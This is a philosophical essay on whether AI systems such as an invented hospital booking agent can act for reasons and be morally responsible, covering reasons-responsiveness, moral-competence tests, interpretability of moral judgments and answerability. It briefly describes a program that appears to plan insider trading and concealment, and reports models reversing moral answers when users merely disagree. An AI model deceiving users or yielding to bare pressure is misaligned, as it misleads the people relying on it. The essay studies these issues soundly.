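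This diagnosis of the dispute between Floridi and Sanders and their critics is largely right. If "moral agent" means an adaptive source of good or evil, the booking agent is one, and Johnson need not deny any fact about it. Floridi and Sanders already said in 2004 that it is not a moral agent in the sense of something that deserves praise or blame. They still disagree with Johnson about which level of abstraction to use, but that choice depends partly on whether one wants to repair the software or find out who deployed it.

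The diagnosis fits List and Keshet much less well. Both are talking about responsibility in the full sense, the kind that makes blame appropriate, but they disagree about what could have it. A machine could meet List's conditions by being organised in the right way. Keshet thinks the machine's states must also mean something to the machine. Engineers might build a booking agent that weighs the patients' needs, acts on its judgment, remembers what it promised and corrects itself when it has been unfair, without any of this meaning anything to it. Formosa and Ryan say that a sufficiently general machine without consciousness would be the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent. Philosophers who think a moral agent needs a mind can accept that equivalence and still deny that the woman could fairly blame the booking agent, and agreeing on what the words mean would not resolve that disagreement.

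## Acting for reasons

List and Keshet disagree about whether a responsible agent needs a mind, but both expect it to respond to reasons. Getting the right result does not show that an agent has done this. Suppose the booking agent postpones the woman so that a man with a ruptured appendix can have the theatre. His condition is a normative reason for the postponement, a consideration that counts in favour of it. But if the software moved her only because it fills slots alphabetically and his name begins with A, it acted in accordance with a good reason without acting for it.

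### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not because of that reason. Imagine a man who has promised to visit his sister and also wants to see a football match in her town. He forgets the promise and drives there for the match. The promise was a reason to go, but the match was his motivating reason, the one he acted on. Davidson thought that this "because" is causal. On his view, the reason for which someone acts consists of a desire, or some similar attitude, and a belief, which together cause the act.

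It is not quite enough for a reason to cause an act, as Davidson showed ten years later. He described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows that letting go would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the fall, but he does not drop the man intentionally. Davidson concluded that the reason has to cause the act in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. The same problem can arise with software. Suppose a doctor attaches a note to the woman's file warning that a delay would be dangerous, and the note is so long that it crashes the overnight run. She keeps her slot because of the note, but not for the reason the doctor gave in it.

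*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program whose output suggests a motive it does not have. The program announces whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, deciding each by a coin toss. One time in four, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to conceal a crime, but nothing in the program selected concealment for its benefits.

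Davidson's distinction is therefore a problem for anyone who credits machines with reasons because their outputs look reasonable. It also suggests a way to test for reasons. If an agent's reason is among the causes of its act, researchers can alter the reason and see whether the act changes.

### Fischer and Ravizza's account

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a detailed theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that an agent has the control that responsibility requires if the process that produced the act responds to reasons and is the agent's own. This process, which they call the *mechanism*, might be ordinary deliberation, habit, or something a neuroscientist has implanted.

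Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism rather than the whole agent because of cases like Frankfurt's. Jones could not have done otherwise, since Black would have stepped in. But Jones's own deliberation produced the act, and without Black it would have led him to act differently if he had seen a good enough reason to. So they consider other possible situations in which the same mechanism operates, and ask what the agent would do there.

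Responsiveness has two components. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons recognised. A smoker who sees that her cough is a sufficient reason to stop, and lights another cigarette, is receptive to the reason but does not react to it. Fischer and Ravizza compare three standards:

- *Strong reasons-responsiveness*: whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise.
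- *Weak reasons-responsiveness*: there is at least one possible situation in which the mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason.
- *Moderate reasons-responsiveness*: the agent recognises reasons in a regular pattern, including some moral reasons, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

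The strong standard would excuse too many people, including the smoker, who is responsible for lighting the cigarette even though she acted against her own better judgment. The weak standard would hold some people responsible who should be excused. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a man who attacks ferry passengers with a sabre and would spare one only for some bizarre reason. He meets the weak standard but seems too deranged to be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza therefore adopt the moderate standard.

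An agent's responses to reasons must follow a regular pattern, so that an observer can understand how the agent ranks them. Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket were £1,000 but go if it were £2,000 does not meet this requirement. The pattern must also include moral reasons. A psychopath who responds only to risks to himself does not qualify, and neither would a scheduler that responds only to how full the theatres are.

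Surprisingly, Fischer and Ravizza require only one instance of reacting to a sufficient reason. They think reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire but not for his daughter's wedding. He can therefore react to a sufficient reason to go out, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that fear of the fire engages a different mechanism, but they have no precise rule for deciding when two mechanisms are the same.

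The mechanism must also be the agent's own. If a neuroscientist secretly implants a mechanism that responds well to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza do not hold the victim responsible for what it leads him to do, because he has never taken responsibility for the mechanism. A child takes responsibility for hers gradually, by coming to see that her choices have effects, accepting that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them, and basing both beliefs on evidence, such as how her parents respond to her.

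It is hard to say what would count as a machine taking responsibility. A language model can generate "I take responsibility for the delay" on its first day of use, which shows very little. A booking agent with a lasting record of its decisions, and of what patients said about them, might come closer to forming the view of itself that the condition requires. The condition is odd even for people, because a philosopher who sincerely decided that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would apparently stop owning her deliberation and so escape responsibility.

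### An invented test of the booking agent

The numbers in this example are invented. In the original case the booking agent postpones the woman, and a tester then runs twenty altered versions. Ten of the changes each give a sufficient reason to leave her slot alone. For instance, a new scan shows that delay would be dangerous, or the other patient's doctor reports that he can safely wait. The remaining ten make no moral difference, such as listing the other patient first or rewording a sentence. The tester records whether the agent's assessment treats each relevant change as a sufficient reason to keep her slot, and whether the agent then keeps it. Five agents might give these results:

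| Agent | Relevant changes it assesses as sufficient (of 10) | Relevant changes after which it keeps her slot (of 10) | Irrelevant changes after which it keeps her slot (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reliable | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erratic | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second column shows receptivity, and comparing it with the third shows reactivity. A strongly responsive agent would have a record like Ideal's, though ten cases cannot establish how Ideal would behave in every possible case. Reliable looks moderately responsive. So does Stubborn, because Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to react only once, though anyone who shares Mele's worry will find this requirement too lenient. Narrow meets only the weak standard.

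The last column shows that reordering the names affects Erratic as much as a dangerous scan does, so the scan is probably not what makes the difference. Without that column, Erratic would seem to respond to about half of the reasons. The column also helps to rule out luck. An agent that tossed a coin would match or beat Reliable's eight out of ten about 5% of the time, but the chance that it would also leave all ten irrelevant cases unchanged in the same try is only about 1 in 19,000.

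Total scores can still mislead. Suppose some of the relevant changes raised the risk of lasting harm from a delay, and Reliable treated a 30% risk as sufficient but a 40% risk as insufficient. It would still score nine out of ten for receptivity, even though the pattern would make no sense. The tester also has to trust the agent's written assessment, which may not match what produced the decision.

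### Two arguments about moral judgment in machines

Passing such a test would not satisfy Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they object to weapons that would select and attack targets without a human decision. One of their arguments is that nobody can fully codify morality. They think no list of rules, however long, would let someone without moral judgment reach the right answer in every case. They conclude that a machine cannot exercise moral judgment, because it can only follow its rules.

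The booking agent shows why this is plausible. A rule to postpone the less urgent patient can be unfair if she is less urgent on paper only because the hospital cancelled her last scan. A programmer can add an exception for cancelled scans, but then someone has to decide what to do when a patient cancelled her own scan because she could not afford the bus fare. A good human scheduler does not need a separate rule for each of these cases.

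The argument is strong against rule-based software but much weaker against a language model, because nobody wrote the model's moral rules. Those who deny that morality is codifiable mean that people cannot state it in principles that a person without judgment could apply. That claim allows for a physical process that produces good judgments, as brains sometimes do. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, but calling that function a "rule" uses the word in a different sense. Experiments would have to show whether such a network produces good judgments reliably.

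Purves, Jenkins and Strawser separately argue that even a machine that never made a mistake would do the right thing for the wrong reasons, or for no reasons at all. Some philosophers, like Davidson, think that acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire. Others think it requires taking a consideration to count in favour of the act. Purves and his co-authors think machines can't meet either requirement. They compare an autonomous weapon to a racist who joins the army to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but who obeys every law of war. Most people would object to deploying him even if he killed only legitimate targets.

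But the racist acts for a terrible reason, while a machine of the kind they describe acts for none. People object to him partly because of his hatred and partly because they fear he will break the rules when nobody is watching. A soldier who feels nothing about his targets is a closer comparison, and the objection to deploying him seems weaker. A patient might also reasonably prefer a scheduler that gets the answer right without acting for a reason to a well-meaning one that often gets it wrong.

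These replies bear on whether people may use such machines. The argument still implies that the machines aren't responsible, because something that never acts for reasons has nothing to answer for. To resist that conclusion, one has to argue that machines can take something as a reason. Functionalists can do so by saying that taking the woman's pain as a reason just means having a state that represents her pain and weighs against postponing her in the right range of cases. Some philosophers reply that one must also feel such a reason. If the functionalists are right, we can learn a good deal from experiments about whether machines act for reasons.

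### Persuading an algorithm

Sceptics sometimes say that people can program an algorithm but not persuade it. If so, moral criticism of a machine would be pointless. The sceptics are right about the rule-based scheduler. The woman could explain to it that her urgency score is out of date, but this would have no effect unless a programmer had provided for it.

With a language model, by contrast, an argument can change the decision. Suppose the woman's daughter writes to the booking agent that her mother's score is low only because the hospital cancelled a scan. The message becomes part of the text that the network processes, and the agent restores the booking without anyone changing the code or the network's parameters. This differs from pressing a button because the effect of persuasion depends on what the argument says and how good it is. A sceptic could object that the daughter has still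 only supplied an input, but people also change their minds because of what they see and hear.

The evidence about current models is less favourable on that point. *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting on Google DeepMind's work, summarised in *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling* (2026), describes models that reverse their moral answers when a user merely disagrees or when the wording changes. Giving way to bare disagreement does not show that an agent is open to reason. A proper experiment would give the booking agent the daughter's argument, an irrelevant argument of the same length, and a plain demand to change the decision. If all three worked equally well, the agent would not be responding to the reasons in the daughter's argument. The experiment should also include people for comparison, since they sometimes give way to insistence too.

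In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current models already display some reasons-responsiveness. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. In her example, someone assessing a friend's mediocre novel cannot be both a fully honest critic and a helpful friend. She argues that no fixed rule settles such cases, so a model that handles them must work out what counts as honesty or harm in the situation and balance one against the other. She adds that a system able to respond to its users' reasons might also respond to its own.

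Her evidence makes weak reasons-responsiveness plausible, and she says this is enough for the kind of agency she has in mind. But Fischer and Ravizza rejected the weak standard for responsibility in favour of the moderate one. She also moves too quickly from the system's tracking other people's reasons to its having reasons of its own. A chess program can track the threat that gives its opponent a reason to move a bishop, but nobody infers from this that the program has its own reasons. A model whose regard for a patient's interests depends entirely on its instructions may be tracking what its user cares about in much the same way.

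### Responding to reasons without consciousness

In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that moral agents must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Gudmunsen argues that consciousness is unnecessary because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Critics object that we do know other people are conscious, and that a concept can have a condition that is very hard to check. Gudmunsen responds by limiting the argument to non-humans, since we don't know whether they are conscious.

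This answers the first objection, but the second seems to survive, because consciousness could be a hidden condition of moral agency. Goldsmiths could recognise gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, even though having the right atomic number was always a condition of being gold. The argument shows only that people don't check for consciousness before treating something as a moral agent, not that consciousness is unnecessary.

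Gudmunsen describes a "moral decision machine" to show that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but does not conclude that present machines are moral agents. Gudmunsen argues that even the moral decision machine would not be responsible, because it relies on moral deference, meaning it takes its moral judgments from someone else. A human scheduler could do something similar by asking the hospital's ethicist about every patient and doing whatever she says. Her judgments would change whenever the reasons did, and so would his decisions, but he would not be making the moral judgments himself.

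This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. Gudmunsen thinks designed systems generally fail this requirement, though some kinds of design might meet it, and proposes letting artificial agents evolve instead. Evolution may not help. Natural selection has no intentions, so it cannot manipulate anyone, but an evolved agent doesn't choose its starting values either. And a language model does not defer to anyone in particular when it answers a question that nobody in its training data asked. The charge of deference is strongest when a model reproduces a familiar verdict, so it matters how many of its moral judgments do that.

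### How models' judgments shift with context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 language models change their moral choices when the description of a case changes. They started from 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for the sake of some benefit, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each:

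- The *consequentialist* variation stated explicitly what breaking the rule would achieve or prevent.
- The *emotional* variation described the suffering vividly, with details like terrified screams.
- The *relational* variation replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family.

Each model answered every version 60 times, across three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options. Sauter and Schirmer then subtracted the probability of breaking the rule in the original case from the probability in the variation. If a model chose to kill the leader in 20% of its answers to the original case and in 30% when the hostages were family, the shift was 10 percentage points.

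In the original cases, 19 of the 22 models tended to keep the rule. Almost all became more willing to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that initially kept the rule more firmly shifted about as much as the others. So a developer who knows that a model usually follows a rule still does not know how easily a change of context will make the model more willing to break it.

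In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, people's judgments also shifted, most in response to relational changes (12.2 points), followed by emotional (10.5) and consequentialist ones (8.3). Most models, however, reacted most strongly to the consequentialist changes. A model's agreement with people on the original cases did little to predict whether its judgment would shift where theirs did.

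The experiment's design makes it doubtful that these shifts are responses to reasons. The researchers kept the outcomes the same and changed mainly what the description emphasised. A judge perfectly receptive to reasons might not change their answer on learning that the hostages were screaming, because they would already have assumed that hostages are terrified. Only the relational change clearly adds a fact, and philosophers disagree about how far family ties can justify breaking a moral rule. The experiment shows that context affects models' choices in a consistent direction, but not that the models are responding to stronger reasons. The same doubt applies to the people in the survey.

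### Whether models have machinery for moral judgment

Behavioural tests cannot show which part of a model produces a moral answer. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined the internal workings of 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They wanted to know whether the components that influence a moral answer respond to moral content, to judgment by any standard, or only to the word "morally".

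The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. A pair about prudence contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it, and other pairs concern manners, taste or the quality of evidence. A last group only describes how good or bad a thing or situation is. Five people rated the pairs without knowing what each was meant to illustrate, and the researchers kept 227 on which the ratings largely agreed. The models then completed each phrase, for example "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", with and without the final "morally".

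The main experiment worked as follows. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. The researchers ran the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards words like "right" and away from words like "wrong". They repeated this for every head and worked out each head's share of the total effect. In each model, they had already identified ten heads that seemed to be moral ones, using other pairs. The crucial figure was

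$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the ten heads on moral pairs}}{\text{share of the ten heads on other normative pairs}}$$

If the heads specialised in morality, $\rho$ would be well above 1. Averaged over the 14 models, it was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads contributed about the same share to the model's judgements of cruelty as to its judgements of a forgotten tent. Without the word, their share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads, so they were not just detecting the word. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between the model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

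A different technique breaks a network's internal state into many separate features. An earlier search had found features that seemed to mark moral content, but in one small model they were mostly detecting the cue word "morally". Their average activation on moral phrases fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally", and on neutral phrases it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was added. Someone who saw only the original result might have concluded that these features were the model's moral concepts.

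The models did represent more than the word. When they were asked which standard a phrase was about, their answers matched those of the human raters 81 to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues removed the internal direction that carried this information from eight models, and in seven of them the preference for the better moral option weakened by 2 to 11%. So the distinction between moral and practical matters affects the verdict only slightly.

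This does not count much against machine moral agency. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate faculty for moral judgment or use a general capacity for evaluating conduct, and nobody thinks people would stop being responsible if the second view were true. The more important finding is that some internal states cause the verdict and respond to what the phrase describes, which is part of what Davidson's "because" requires. But the models were small by current standards, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and they were completing phrases rather than acting.

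### What a test of moral competence has to rule out

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a programme for such testing in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that he does not think current systems are competent, though future ones might be.

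A test of moral reasoning first has to rule out memorization. Models have read most of the standard dilemmas and much of what philosophers have written about them, so they may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without doing any. The roadmap calls this the facsimile problem and recommends unfamiliar cases in which imitation leads to the wrong answer. In one, described in Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the son's genetic half-brother, which may sound like incest, but the moral considerations are quite different. A model that condemns the donation as incest is probably relying on word associations.

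A test also has to rule out the possibility that a model's answers depend on the wording or format of the question. Haas and her colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over different wordings, which makes their estimates steadier but hides the effect of wording in their main results.

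It remains to test whether a model can tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Tests should therefore vary both kinds of detail, as in the invented booking example. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In all eight models tested, irrelevant changes altered how many considerations a model listed but left their moral content largely the same. The two results are compatible, because a model can be consistent about which considerations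 it lists and still miss an important one.

Even a very good result would not show that an agent acts on its moral judgments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral competence, which is identifying and evaluating considerations, from moral agency, which requires acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. The booking agent might identify every consideration in the woman's favour when a tester asks for its opinion, and still postpone her booking when running the schedule.

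## Giving reasons: justification, explanation and answerability

When the woman asks why the hospital postponed her operation, a complete record of the program's calculations would probably not satisfy her, because she wants to know what could justify the delay. If Angela Smith is right that all moral responsibility is answerability, then being responsible for something is the same as being open to requests for this kind of justification.

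### Being open to the demand

T. M. Scanlon defends a view of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He starts from what he calls judgment-sensitive attitudes, which a rational person has when she judges that there is enough reason for them and loses when she judges that there isn't. Belief, intention and resentment are examples. Hunger isn't one, because a man who knows he has eaten enough can still feel hungry. On Scanlon's view, others can properly ask a person to defend her judgment-sensitive attitudes and the acts that express them. If she has no defence, those who morally criticise her are calling on her to admit that she was wrong.

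Smith extends this to things that people don't choose, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday, an example she discusses in a 2005 article. The lapse may show how much the friendship matters to the person who forgot, so the friend can fairly ask how it happened. Smith thinks such requests are appropriate *in principle*, though nobody has to make them and a stranger might have no business doing so.

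An agent can also be answerable without having a good answer. A surgeon who postpones a patient's operation to play golf has no justification, and this counts against her because she is answerable. A storm has no justification either, but nobody could expect one from it. So if the booking agent gave the woman a terrible reason, that would not exempt it from responsibility. To exempt it, someone would have to show that asking it for a justification makes no more sense than asking a storm for one.

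The surgeon's conduct, unlike storm damage, also implies something the patient can dispute, namely that her pain matters less than a round of golf. This is a large part of why these philosophers tie responsibility to reasons and not simply to harm.

### What a justification does that a causal explanation does not

A reason can explain an act without justifying it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, which saves him a trip to the doctor. This reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he is putting other people at risk and knows his doctor could test him just as well.

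Some causal explanations don't mention anything the agent saw in favour of the act. Suppose a human scheduler postponed the woman's surgery because he was tired and the other patient's file lay on top of the pile. Another scheduler might tell her that the other patient would have died that night, and that her surgeon thought a week's delay was safe. If what he says is true, he is citing normative reasons. He is also claiming them as his own. The hospital's lawyer could repeat his words in court without ever having acted for those reasons.

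The woman can then argue with him. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) distinguish disagreements of fact from disagreements of relation, which concern what the facts count for or against. If she says that the other patient was never in danger, she disagrees about a fact. If she accepts all the facts but thinks that the other patient's need did not outweigh hers because the hospital had already postponed her twice, she disagrees about a relation. The story about the pile of files leaves her only the facts to dispute, since nobody has claimed that the order of the pile counts in favour of anything.

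A justification also commits the speaker in later cases. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats asserting something as taking on a commitment. The speaker has to defend the claim if someone challenges it and accept what follows from it, and other people may rely on it. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a child, but only the child then has to accept that the thing is coloured and isn't green. A scheduler who says that the woman's low risk justified the delay is committed to delaying his own mother too if her risk is just as low. He can point to a relevant difference or admit that he was wrong about the woman, but he can't ignore what he said.

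### Three answers to the same patient

Imagine three versions of the booking software. Each has postponed the woman, and each produces some output when she asks why.

The rule-based version prints the rule that fired: "Urgency score below 4, emergency case waiting: move to next free slot." This is an accurate causal explanation, because that line of code did move her. It also mentions an emergency, which could be a normative reason, but it was the rule's author who saw it as one. The woman can still use the output to check whether her score was below 4. If the rule seems unfair, she knows which policy to take up with the hospital, though she can't take it up with the program.

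The next version is a trained classifier, which has learned from past cases to sort patients into "postpone" and "keep". Nobody wrote its rules, so engineers often use a separate method to estimate how much each feature of her file contributed. One of the best known, SHAP, borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where it was a way of dividing a joint payoff fairly between players. Suppose the classifier gives a typical patient a 20% probability of postponement. The woman's low urgency score would by itself raise this to 50%, and her missing scan would by itself raise it to 30%, but together they raise it to 90%. What each feature adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

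$$\text{urgency score: } \frac{(50-20)+(90-30)}{2}=45 \qquad \text{missing scan: } \frac{(30-20)+(90-50)}{2}=25$$

The contributions add up to 70 points, the difference between 20% and 90%. (The percentages are invented.) The woman learns that the missing scan counted against her, but not why it should have. If the hospital cancelled the scan, the gap probably shouldn't have been held against her.

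Philosophers disagree about whether such weights supply reasons of any kind. Another popular method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the case in question. Babic and colleagues point out that this model can't fit the classifier's behaviour everywhere, so another patient might get quite different weights from the same classifier. They conclude that these methods don't supply motivating reasons, because they rationalise decisions afterwards. They also conclude that the methods don't supply good normative reasons, because they don't reliably track moral considerations. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful. They use "motivating reason" for any information that plays the right role in producing an output, whether or not the system is aware of it, and think that feature weights can help people find it. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and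 the method highlights the snow, people can see that the snow was its reason and that something has gone wrong.

Even on the more hopeful view, the number 25 gives the woman only a clue, not an answer. For an answer, she can ask a member of staff why a scan that the hospital cancelled counted against her, and they may defend counting it or agree that it was unfair.

The language model writes her a paragraph stating that a man with a ruptured appendix needed the theatre that day, that her surgeon's notes described her condition as stable, and that a short delay therefore seemed the lesser harm. If these claims are true, the paragraph supplies normative reasons, and she can dispute any of them. She might reply that the notes are three months old, and if the software can act on her reply, it might restore her booking. Of the three outputs, only this paragraph has the form of a justification.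 Whether it also gives the motivating reason is an empirical question, which researchers try to answer with experiments on confabulation and unfaithful explanation. She also can't tell from the paragraph alone whether the booking agent will treat the next patient the same way.

### Discerning a machine's reasons

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) makes giving reasons part of what an action is, whereas the accounts discussed so far treat it as something an agent does after acting. In Hooker and Kim's view, behaviour is an action only if it can be explained both by a mechanism, such as a brain or a neural network, and as the outcome of deliberation, based on reasons the agent gives. A mosquito's bite has only the first kind of explanation, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito deliberated, and the same is true of a hiccup. But someone who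 holds her breath to stop the hiccups is acting, because she can explain that people have often told her it works, even if that is not a good reason.

People can therefore treat a machine as an agent only if they can discern its reasons. Hooker (2018), in an earlier paper also titled *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, gives the example of a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, the robot replies that its joints are rusting and that washing up would make this worse. She asks how it knows, and it says the mechanic found the rust and advised it to stay away from water. If she can routinely have such exchanges with the robot, Hooker thinks she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she understands its program well enough to predict everything it does. The robot doesn't need feelings, and it can be as hard to understand as people often are. It also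 doesn't have to explain every movement of its arms, since people too do some things out of habit, such as brushing their teeth.

In their joint article, Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. A machine built on such networks must therefore also generate reasons that others can test. Those reasons must be stated generally enough to show their real purpose. Suppose a designer gives a self-driving ambulance a long list of instructions to use its siren for non-emergency patients, each covering one route at one time of day. Each instruction looks harmless because it would hardly ever apply. But the real reason behind all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, other drivers would stop making way.

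Hooker and Kim go much further and argue that a truly autonomous action cannot be unethical. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient must accept convenience as a reason for everyone to lie. But if everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies, and the liar's reason would no longer support lying. They conclude that the reason is incoherent and can't explain the lie, so the lie is not an action. This is hard to accept, because the liar's wish to deceive explains the lie whatever would happen if everyone did the same. It is also awkward for a theory of responsibility, because a scheduler who lied to the woman for his own convenience would not have acted, and so would have nothing to answer for. Hooker seems willing to give up responsibility. In the earlier paper he calls the question of whether a robot or its designer is responsible a "nonproblem" and recommends working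 on incentives instead.

The claim about discerning reasons doesn't depend on any of this and seems largely right. However, it concerns how people can *treat* a machine, not what the machine is, since a castaway whose language nobody else speaks still acts for reasons. But the woman can't challenge a reason that nobody can find, so a machine whose reasons can't be discovered could not take part in the practice of answering, even if it were an agent.

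### Helping a person answer, and answering for oneself

Most research on explainable AI instead aims to let a human answer for what a machine produced. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, says that theories of responsibility concentrate on the agent, who must have control and know what she is doing, and neglect the people she is responsible *to*. Suppose a judge follows a program's recommendation to keep someone in prison for longer but can't say why the program made it. She doesn't fully know what she is doing, and she can't give the prisoner the explanation that a prisoner is entitled to ask for. Coeckelbergh therefore values technical explanations as a means to the judge's own answer. She doesn't have to give a complete causal history, which people rarely want from each other, but she has to be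 able to pick out what matters to the person asking. Coeckelbergh also doubts that society should automate decisions so fast or so numerous that the question "why?" always comes too late.

He explicitly assumes that only humans can be responsible. His argument therefore gives a good reason to demand answers from the hospital, but no reason to think that the booking agent could not also give them.

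Baum and colleagues explain in more detail why the human needs to know the machine's reasons. By responsibility they mean blameworthiness, not answerability, but the same point applies to both. In their example, a hiring program recommends rejecting a Black woman called April because of a hidden bias, and a manager, Herbert, who reasonably trusts the program, rejects her. He knows he is rejecting her but can't know he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. If he could see that the program had given weight to her race, or to her hobbies and postcode, he would at least have grounds for suspicion.

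His position is worse if he and the program disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April in his top three and the program does not. Its ranking may reflect bias, or a pattern of people with her qualifications leaving quickly for better jobs. Without its reasons he can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Keeping a human in charge therefore achieves little when the two disagree, which is when it should matter most, since a program that always agreed with Herbert would be no use to him. Knowing how often each had been right before might help, but Baum and colleagues reply that the two records may be equally good, or hard to establish.

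The same could happen to a duty manager who has to approve the booking agent's decisions. If she can tell the woman only that the system ranked the other patient higher, she has reported a cause but has not justified the decision. Better explanations would help her answer, but they would not make the software answerable. Similarly, a clear X-ray helps a doctor justify an operation, but it is the doctor who gives the justification. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be appropriate to explain some outputs by the system's own practical reasons. Even if they are right, a person could discover those reasons and use them in her own answer without the system answering for anything.

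Babic and colleagues think that a human can justify a machine's decision without knowing its motivating reasons. They compare this to an American appeals court, which normally reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to find out what motivated her, unless there is evidence of something like a bribe. Likewise, a patient low in the queue for a kidney should hear whether the ranking is morally acceptable, given how much each patient needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether race played any part. Knowing how the program works is not enough to show this. In their example, a perfectly transparent program ranks patients fairly except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car, and understanding it would only make people trust it less.

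This is persuasive about when patients should accept a decision, but it gives the machine no part in answering for that decision. A trial judge's opinion counts as her answer because she signed it and the legal system treats it as hers. If the hospital works out a justification for something its software did, the answer is the hospital's. Babic and his co-authors would presumably agree, since they are sceptical about automating justification at all.

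### Whether an agent has to be able to say why

Müller reports a worry that people hold machines to a double standard, since humans often explain their own decisions badly. The same worry applies to the argument against machine responsibility, which requires an agent to give its reasons to others. Requiring the agent to have actually given a reason is far too strong, because people do most things without anyone asking why. Requiring only that the agent be able to give a reason if asked is more plausible, but this too excludes people who seem responsible.

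In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. If someone asked Huck to justify himself, he would probably say that he had been too weak to do the right thing. Nomy Arpaly argues that he deserves praise anyway, because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is an excellent reason even though he can't identify it as one. Some people can't put any reason into words. A stroke, for example, can leave a woman unable to produce sentences but with much of her judgment intact. If she shoves another patient, he can still demand to know what she was doing, and she can show that she is sorry.

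Skilled experts are a less extreme case. An experienced nurse may move a man up the list because he looks ill to her, before any measurement has changed, and be unable to say what she noticed. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Baum and colleagues suggest that some trained systems may similarly produce good recommendations without any reasoning process to report. The nurse can still say that her impressions have usually been right, which is a reason to rely on her, if not a reason why this man needs the theatre more than someone else does. She will also look again if a colleague points out that he only looks pale because of the lighting.

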